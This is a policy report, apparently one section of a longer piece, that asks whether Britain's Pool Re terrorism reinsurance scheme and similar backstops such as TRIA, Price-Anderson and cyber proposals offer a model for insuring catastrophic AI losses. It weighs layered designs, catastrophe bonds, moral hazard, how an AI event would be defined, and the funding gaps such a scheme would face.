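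Other proposals keep private insurers and give the state only the top layer. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The nuclear industry's second layer, by contrast, pays only after a very large accident, so more of a catastrophe could fall to the government under Stetler's plan. The paper's main precedents are Price-Anderson, TRIA, crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice insurance, and do not include Pool Re.

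Trout developed a layered design with 36 co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Not all of them endorse every part of it. Trout now works for AIUC, and several of the others work for insurers or brokers, so their employers would gain from a larger market.

One proposal would have AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, giving it a reason to check their safety and fund shared research. Pool Re is also a mutual, but its members don't cause the attacks it covers, whereas AI developers can prevent the harm they would be insuring.

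Catastrophe bonds, which Pool Re already uses, could add to the mutual's funds. The AI Frontiers essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) roughly estimates how much they could raise. It assumes that five leading developers each pay $10 million a year and that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money annually. Because the risk is so new, investors might demand 10 to 14 per cent a year, enough to cover the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. At those rates, the developers' $50 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

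A developer with better safety scores would pay less. But the $10 million figure is only the essay's plausible amount for a large company. An AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their shares at once. Even the higher estimate only matches the first layer of nuclear cover. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover and that someone would still have to assess the risk before selling one. The essay doesn't mention Pool Re either.

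The government would cover losses above these private layers. Trout and colleagues argue that it already bears this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it promised cover in advance, it could require premiums or security measures in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private firm could produce. To support the scheme, Trout and colleagues propose a law that would make one party strictly liable for certain catastrophic harms, without proof of carelessness, and possibly spread any unpaid liability across the industry. Their chapter on catastrophes uses the nuclear and American terrorism schemes as precedents but does not mention Pool Re.

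CSIS also proposes a layered scheme, but it would have Congress prepare the federal layer now and introduce it in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because a backstop designed without loss data would be largely guesswork. Regulators would also identify which losses insurers had actually excluded. Congress would decide whether to create a backstop, and how large to make it, only after these steps.

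CSIS calls for a TRIA-style backstop in one place, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers Price-Anderson, because industry pays before the government does. It credits Trout and colleagues with sketching an AI version, with a private retention of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But their chapter on catastrophes gives similar figures for nuclear cover, and they describe the proportions in their own AI diagram as illustrative, so the figures are only a starting point.

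CSIS also proposes that Congress define in advance what kind of AI failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, and the case did not settle until January 2024. Victims of an AI disaster could face a similar wait if the law left the definition vague.

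CSIS mentions Pool Re twice, both times describing how bombs drove reinsurers out of the British market. In the second mention, it also cites Pool Re's 2018 extension to cyber terrorism as evidence that an existing backstop can adapt to a digital threat. CSIS does not propose copying Pool Re's fund, ownership or annual payments to the Treasury.

### Estimating the losses first

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would copy an annual exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the relevant lines have had to take part, and at least 90 per cent of them respond.

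In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash, the types of building it damages and how long the provider takes to restore service. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, then calculate how much would fall within their retentions, how much they would pay above them and how much the government would owe.

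In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants released a large amount of radioactive material and caused more than $240 billion in losses. That is well over twice TRIA's yearly cap, so the exercise can show in advance where a backstop would run out.

Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Governments already run war games on AI emergencies, but these seldom produce systematic estimates of the cost. Insurers have the staff and models to produce them. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and an AI version could begin without any promise to pay claims. The essay does not name Pool Re.

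An AI disaster could spread much further than a plane crash, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, so the first estimates of its cost would probably be poor. To set a premium, an insurer would also need to know how likely a disaster is, which even good cost estimates would not show. An expert survey like the one Trout proposed in 2024 could supply probabilities, though nobody could check them against a record of past disasters.

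## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Insurers are wary of AI for much the same reasons that reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in 1992. They struggle to price the risk, and one event could bring thousands of claims at once. The comparison is weaker for those who cause the harm, because insurers could inspect a frontier AI developer and offer it lower premiums for making its models safer, but they had no such influence over the IRA.

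### What carries over

Insurers have long judged new risks against nine criteria, known as the Berliner framework. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much an insurer can find out about its customers' use of AI. Terrorism would probably have failed the first two in 1992. Pool Re did not change that, but the Treasury took on the unlimited part of the loss, and private firms later returned to insure a fixed part of the rest.

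The shortage of data troubles Cristian Trout less than it does most people. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and often, whereas nobody can melt down a reactor to gather data. He worries more about how fast AI is improving. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can finish without help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year policy, an insurer will be covering agents that can handle tasks about eight times as long as when the policy began.

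AI losses could be even more correlated than losses from a bomb. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that the clearest new problem for insurers is dependence on a few models, because a fault in one can lead to claims against many insurers at once. A reinsurer can diversify by covering both bombs in London and storms in France, but spreading AI cover across the two countries helps less if offices in both run the same model.

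Cover can also disappear quickly. Before 11 September 2001, terrorist attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had barely affected American insurers, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout fears a similar shock from AI, because so many policies cover it without mentioning it.

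The state would probably end up paying for a catastrophe even without a scheme like Pool Re. Jonathan Gray of Pool Re told a House of Lords committee that terrorism risk was arguably always going to end up with the government. Since 2015 the scheme has paid the government more than £2.4 billion for bearing that risk, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

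Cyber attacks show what happens without such a scheme. After an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, having collected no premiums beforehand. *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?* (CSO Online, 2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, who chairs the technical committee of a body that classifies cyber attacks on British organisations, has questioned whether the government should have given the guarantee. A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower defaults, but each rescue gives other companies a reason to expect one, and so to spend less on insurance and security. Economists call this charity hazard. It is a good argument for charging premiums in advance, and it applies as much to AI as to terrorism.

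### Who can prevent the harm?

Pool Re's money mostly goes to victims of terrorism, such as landlords whose buildings are damaged. A landlord can hire guards but can't stop a terrorist group, and a careless landlord mainly endangers one building. Most proposals for AI insurance would instead cover developers against claims from the people they harm, so if insurance made a developer careless, everyone else would be less safe.

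Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and tests costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The tests would prevent $50 million of damage a year on average, so they are worth buying. But a developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that. The tests would save it only $5 million a year on average, so it would skip them.

If an insurer covers the full $10 billion and charges the same premium whether or not the developer runs the tests, the developer saves nothing by running them, and insurance makes the problem worse. But if the insurer checks for the tests and takes $50 million off the premium, the developer will run them, which the threat of a lawsuit could not get it to do.

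Insurance scholars disagree about which of these outcomes is more likely. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Their view has some support from cyber insurance. As Trout, who disagrees with them, concedes, some insurers have provided lawyers after an attack who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer from a lawsuit but makes it harder for the policyholder to fix the fault.

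Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm, but only if the insurer has the means and the motive to check on the companies it covers. It helps most where those companies have weak incentives to be careful. He thinks frontier AI developers do, because they are racing for customers, rivals can copy their safety research, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them.

Trout would therefore require the main developers to buy large amounts of catastrophe-only cover, ideally from a mutual they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own captive insurer, which would depend too much on its parent to police it. Trout's employer, AIUC, did not fund this research.

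His best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government-commissioned report estimated once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the first rate means an accident every four years and the second means one every 200. A 1992 study of accident data found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. American nuclear insurers also inspect each plant and charge more for the worse ones, and their ratings correlate with the regulator's reports.

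This shows that insurers can judge a rare danger with little data, but a reactor changes slowly and an inspector can return to it year after year. Cyber insurance, which covers a faster-moving risk, has a more mixed record. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4 per cent of their premiums, so they had charged enough in total. As Trout accepts, that is little evidence that they charged each customer the right amount, and it is the individual price that would persuade a developer to run the tests. He replies that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity and so slow the race. That benefit is real but smaller, because a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

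Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears that AI risks are uninsurable to prove exaggerated. If they are right, businesses will be able to buy cover for ordinary AI losses and the state will have less to do. But even if cover is plentiful, flat prices would still give developers little reason to be careful.

A government guarantee can add moral hazard of its own. Under TRIA, the US Treasury charges nothing in advance, so an insurer can take on more terrorism risk in central Manhattan without paying the government for the extra exposure. But insurers must still bear substantial losses themselves through the programme's retentions. The programme has also never paid a claim, so there is no claims record to check for carelessness. The case that TRIA created moral hazard therefore rests more on its incentives than on observed behaviour.

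Flood insurance provides better evidence. Schernberg (2026), in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, compared 14 public-private schemes for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body. In both the American flood programme and its British counterpart, Flood Re, premiums too low for the risk have helped to sustain building in high-risk areas. The American programme is also deep in debt. Both schemes collect money in advance, so charging a premium is not enough to discourage risk-taking unless the premium falls when the risk does.

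A closer copy of Pool Re would insure the businesses that AI harms and leave developers out. Claims would be quicker because nobody would have to prove fault first, and insurers could then sue the developer to recover their money. But the scheme wouldn't cover anyone without a policy, like the two minicab drivers in 1993. It also wouldn't cover most deaths and injuries, because Pool Re covers property and lost business. If an AI model helped someone release a deadly virus, damage to buildings would be a minor part of the loss.

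### Who would fill the fund?

Pool Re took 33 years to build a £7.4 billion fund from premiums paid by property owners across Great Britain. An AI pool would have only a handful of frontier developers to collect from, and the potential losses are larger. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers then withdrew cover.

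The table shows how long five developers would take to save $100 billion if the fund earned 5 per cent a year and paid no claims. If they pay in P each year, the fund after n years is

P × (1.05ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.05.

The last column uses an illustrative one-in-100 chance that the disaster happens in any given year. The chance that it happens within n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Total paid in each year | Cost to each developer | Years to reach $100bn | Chance that the disaster comes first |
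|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | 95 | 62% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | 37 | 31% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 9 | 9% |

The first row uses the yearly payment that the AI Frontiers essay treats as plausible for a large company. In the second, developers pay exactly the expected loss, which is $1 billion a year for a one-in-100 annual chance of losing $100 billion. Even then, there would be nearly a one-in-three chance of the disaster happening before the fund was complete.

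Pool Re collects from property owners through their insurers. An AI scheme could similarly collect from businesses that use AI, a larger group than the developers, who would then not have to pay. A million businesses paying $1,000 a year would raise the $1 billion in the second row, but the fund would still take 37 years to fill, and the developers would have less reason to be careful.

The stronger reply is that Pool Re had no real fund when it started either, and got through the Bishopsgate claims because the government backed it. An AI scheme could also rely on the government, but on a far larger scale. At 4 per cent, a $100 billion loan would cost $4 billion a year in interest alone, four times the yearly income in the second row. Other businesses or taxpayers would have to pay if the disaster had also ruined the developers.

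### What would count as an AI event?

Pool Re pays only when the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, and even terrorism is hard to define. Gray told the Lords committee that insurers struggle to distinguish it from malicious damage or state involvement.

An AI event would be harder to define than an act of terrorism. Leung and colleagues note that an insurer might treat a fake video of a company executive as a crime, a confidence trick or a cyber incident. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or just part of the background. If criminals use an AI model to write a virus that shuts down hospitals, a minister could reasonably call it either an AI event or an ordinary cyber attack. As more software includes AI, a loose definition would make the government liable for almost any computer failure, while a strict one would leave victims arguing over how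 the software worked.

One way round this is to judge an event by its size instead of its cause. *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, a 2024 plan from the American group Business Executives for National Security (BENS), proposes this for cyber attacks. The government would only have to establish that an attack was large enough, without sharing any information about who was behind it.

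An AI scheme could go further and pay whenever a widely used model failed for more than, say, 48 hours. That would measure the correlated loss directly, and an independent body could confirm the failure within days. But it would not cover harm that builds up slowly, such as when a model gives slightly wrong medical advice for a year. It would also pay nothing to the victims when a working model helps someone commit a crime.

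### Losses that cross borders or cannot be repaired

Pool Re covers property in England, Scotland and Wales, but an AI model may come from one country, run on computers in a second and do damage in a third. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

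When the party at fault is abroad, a scheme like Pool Re has an advantage over liability insurance. A British business with AI cover could claim without suing a developer in California, just as a shopkeeper with terrorism cover can claim without suing a foreign bomber. But British premiums would then pay for the mistakes of American companies. Britain could charge developers that sell there, but smaller countries might lack the bargaining power to do the same, and the poorest could not afford a guarantee. Tran looks at nuclear treaties and vaccine compensation funds as models for an international scheme, but doubts that governments competing over AI would agree to one.

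Tran also asks why public money should underwrite a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. Pool Re never faced quite this objection, because the shops and offices it covered had not created the risk of bombing. Charging developers the full expected cost would answer much of the objection, if that cost could be estimated.

Some losses would be too large for any fund. Trout cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, or 160 times the $100 billion disaster in the table. Schernberg considers business lost to pandemics uninsurable in the usual sense, and thinks a scheme could offer at most limited emergency cash from the state, mainly for small firms, with insurers handling the payments. An AI disaster on that scale would probably call for something similar.

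Money can't compensate the dead, so for the worst AI risks a premium would matter mainly as a tax on dangerous activity, as in Trout's 2024 plan. Pool Re offers little guidance on such a tax, because the terrorists who create the risk don't pay its premiums.

### Could Pool Re cover cyber attacks?

Britain has already considered extending Pool Re to cyber attacks, which, like an AI catastrophe, can hit thousands of businesses at once. In 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility warned that a cyber scheme might not repeat Pool Re's success. Pool Re had nearly 30 years to build up reserves, but a catastrophic cyber attack might come sooner and cost a great deal, so an unlimited government guarantee could strain the public finances more than terrorism had.

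The BENS plan was more optimistic. Insurers would fund a pool, the US Treasury would guarantee it, and the industry would repay any public money over time. Businesses would have to meet basic security standards to benefit. Eventually Congress would merge the cyber, terrorism and flood schemes into one pool, so that money set aside for one danger could cover losses from another. But a merged pool would also have to deal with the flood programme's debts.

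BENS wanted its pool to cover cyber attacks that insurers exclude as acts of war. Its plan copied Pool Re's financial structure but reversed one of Pool Re's most important limits, the exclusion of war.

In May 2026 the FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, was still arguing for a federal scheme. It noted that American insurers paid only about $3 billion in cyber claims in 2023, although White House economists had estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. By March 2024 the US Treasury had decided to explore what form a federal response should take. GAO, Congress's watchdog, had recommended an assessment of cyber cover in 2022, and its recommendations were still open a year after the Treasury's decision.

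Pool Re wanted to do more. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, it had done preparatory work on a cyber catastrophe scheme with a government backstop. Insurance Insider's *Market initially divided over Pool Re parametric state-backed cyber proposal* reported that the market disagreed about how useful its proposals would be.

In July 2025 Pool Re's chief executive suggested to MPs that its model could cover extreme cyber attacks that private insurers would not (Clementi, 2025, *Letter from Pool Re*). He also listed gaps in Pool Re's existing cover, including undersea power cables, offshore wind farms and nuclear power stations, and cited Covid-19 as a warning of what happens when the government becomes the insurer of first resort. Extending the model would give Pool Re a larger role, but the Jaguar Land Rover guarantee soon illustrated his point.

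The Commons Business and Trade Committee took up the idea that November and urged the government to consider widening Pool Re urgently, according to *MPs urge expansion of government reinsurance schemes as cyber threats rise* (Wells, 2025). Its main reason was that hostile states now use terrorists and criminals as proxies, while some insurers exclude cyber attacks by governments. A business could therefore be left without cover if its insurer blamed a state for an attack and the attack was not certified as terrorism, as Pool Re requires.

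The government has declined to extend Pool Re to further cyber risks. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, had told Parliament in October that it had no plans to do so. In February 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, told the Commons that ministers had accepted four of the committee's recommendations, partly accepted 11 and rejected 10. He regretted that there would be neither a cyber backstop nor an extension of "the brilliant Pool Re" (Hansard, *Business and Trade Committee*, 2026). In June, Gray told the Lords committee that, as he understood it, the Treasury did not want to expand Pool Re's remit and "Cyber Re" was not on its list.

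When an MP asked in April about a separate cyber pool, Rigby replied that insurers already offer cyber cover widely and that businesses should shop around for it (HM Treasury, *Cybercrime*, 2026). That is a fair answer for ordinary attacks, which insurers cover at a profit, but the committee was concerned about attacks so large, or so close to war, that insurers exclude them.

Schernberg finds that private insurers lack the capacity for the most extreme cyber losses and that a state-backed scheme could help. But nobody knows how large those losses could be, and a badly designed scheme could leave taxpayers with an open-ended bill or drive out private insurers. Insurance Insider's *Why calling for a UK cyber backstop is premature* argues that many more businesses need to be insured before a public scheme is possible. Pool Re also has low take-up among small firms.

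Governments have usually waited for a crisis before stepping in. A proposal from the Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group, traced the origins of Pool Re, TRIA and two American schemes for floods and hurricanes. Each followed a catastrophe that had caused a shortage of cover, according to Reinsurance News. Cyber insurers have narrowed their policies but kept selling them, so ministers have been able to leave the market alone. If AI exclusions spread far enough, they could cause a shortage without any catastrophe, and advice to shop around would no longer help much.
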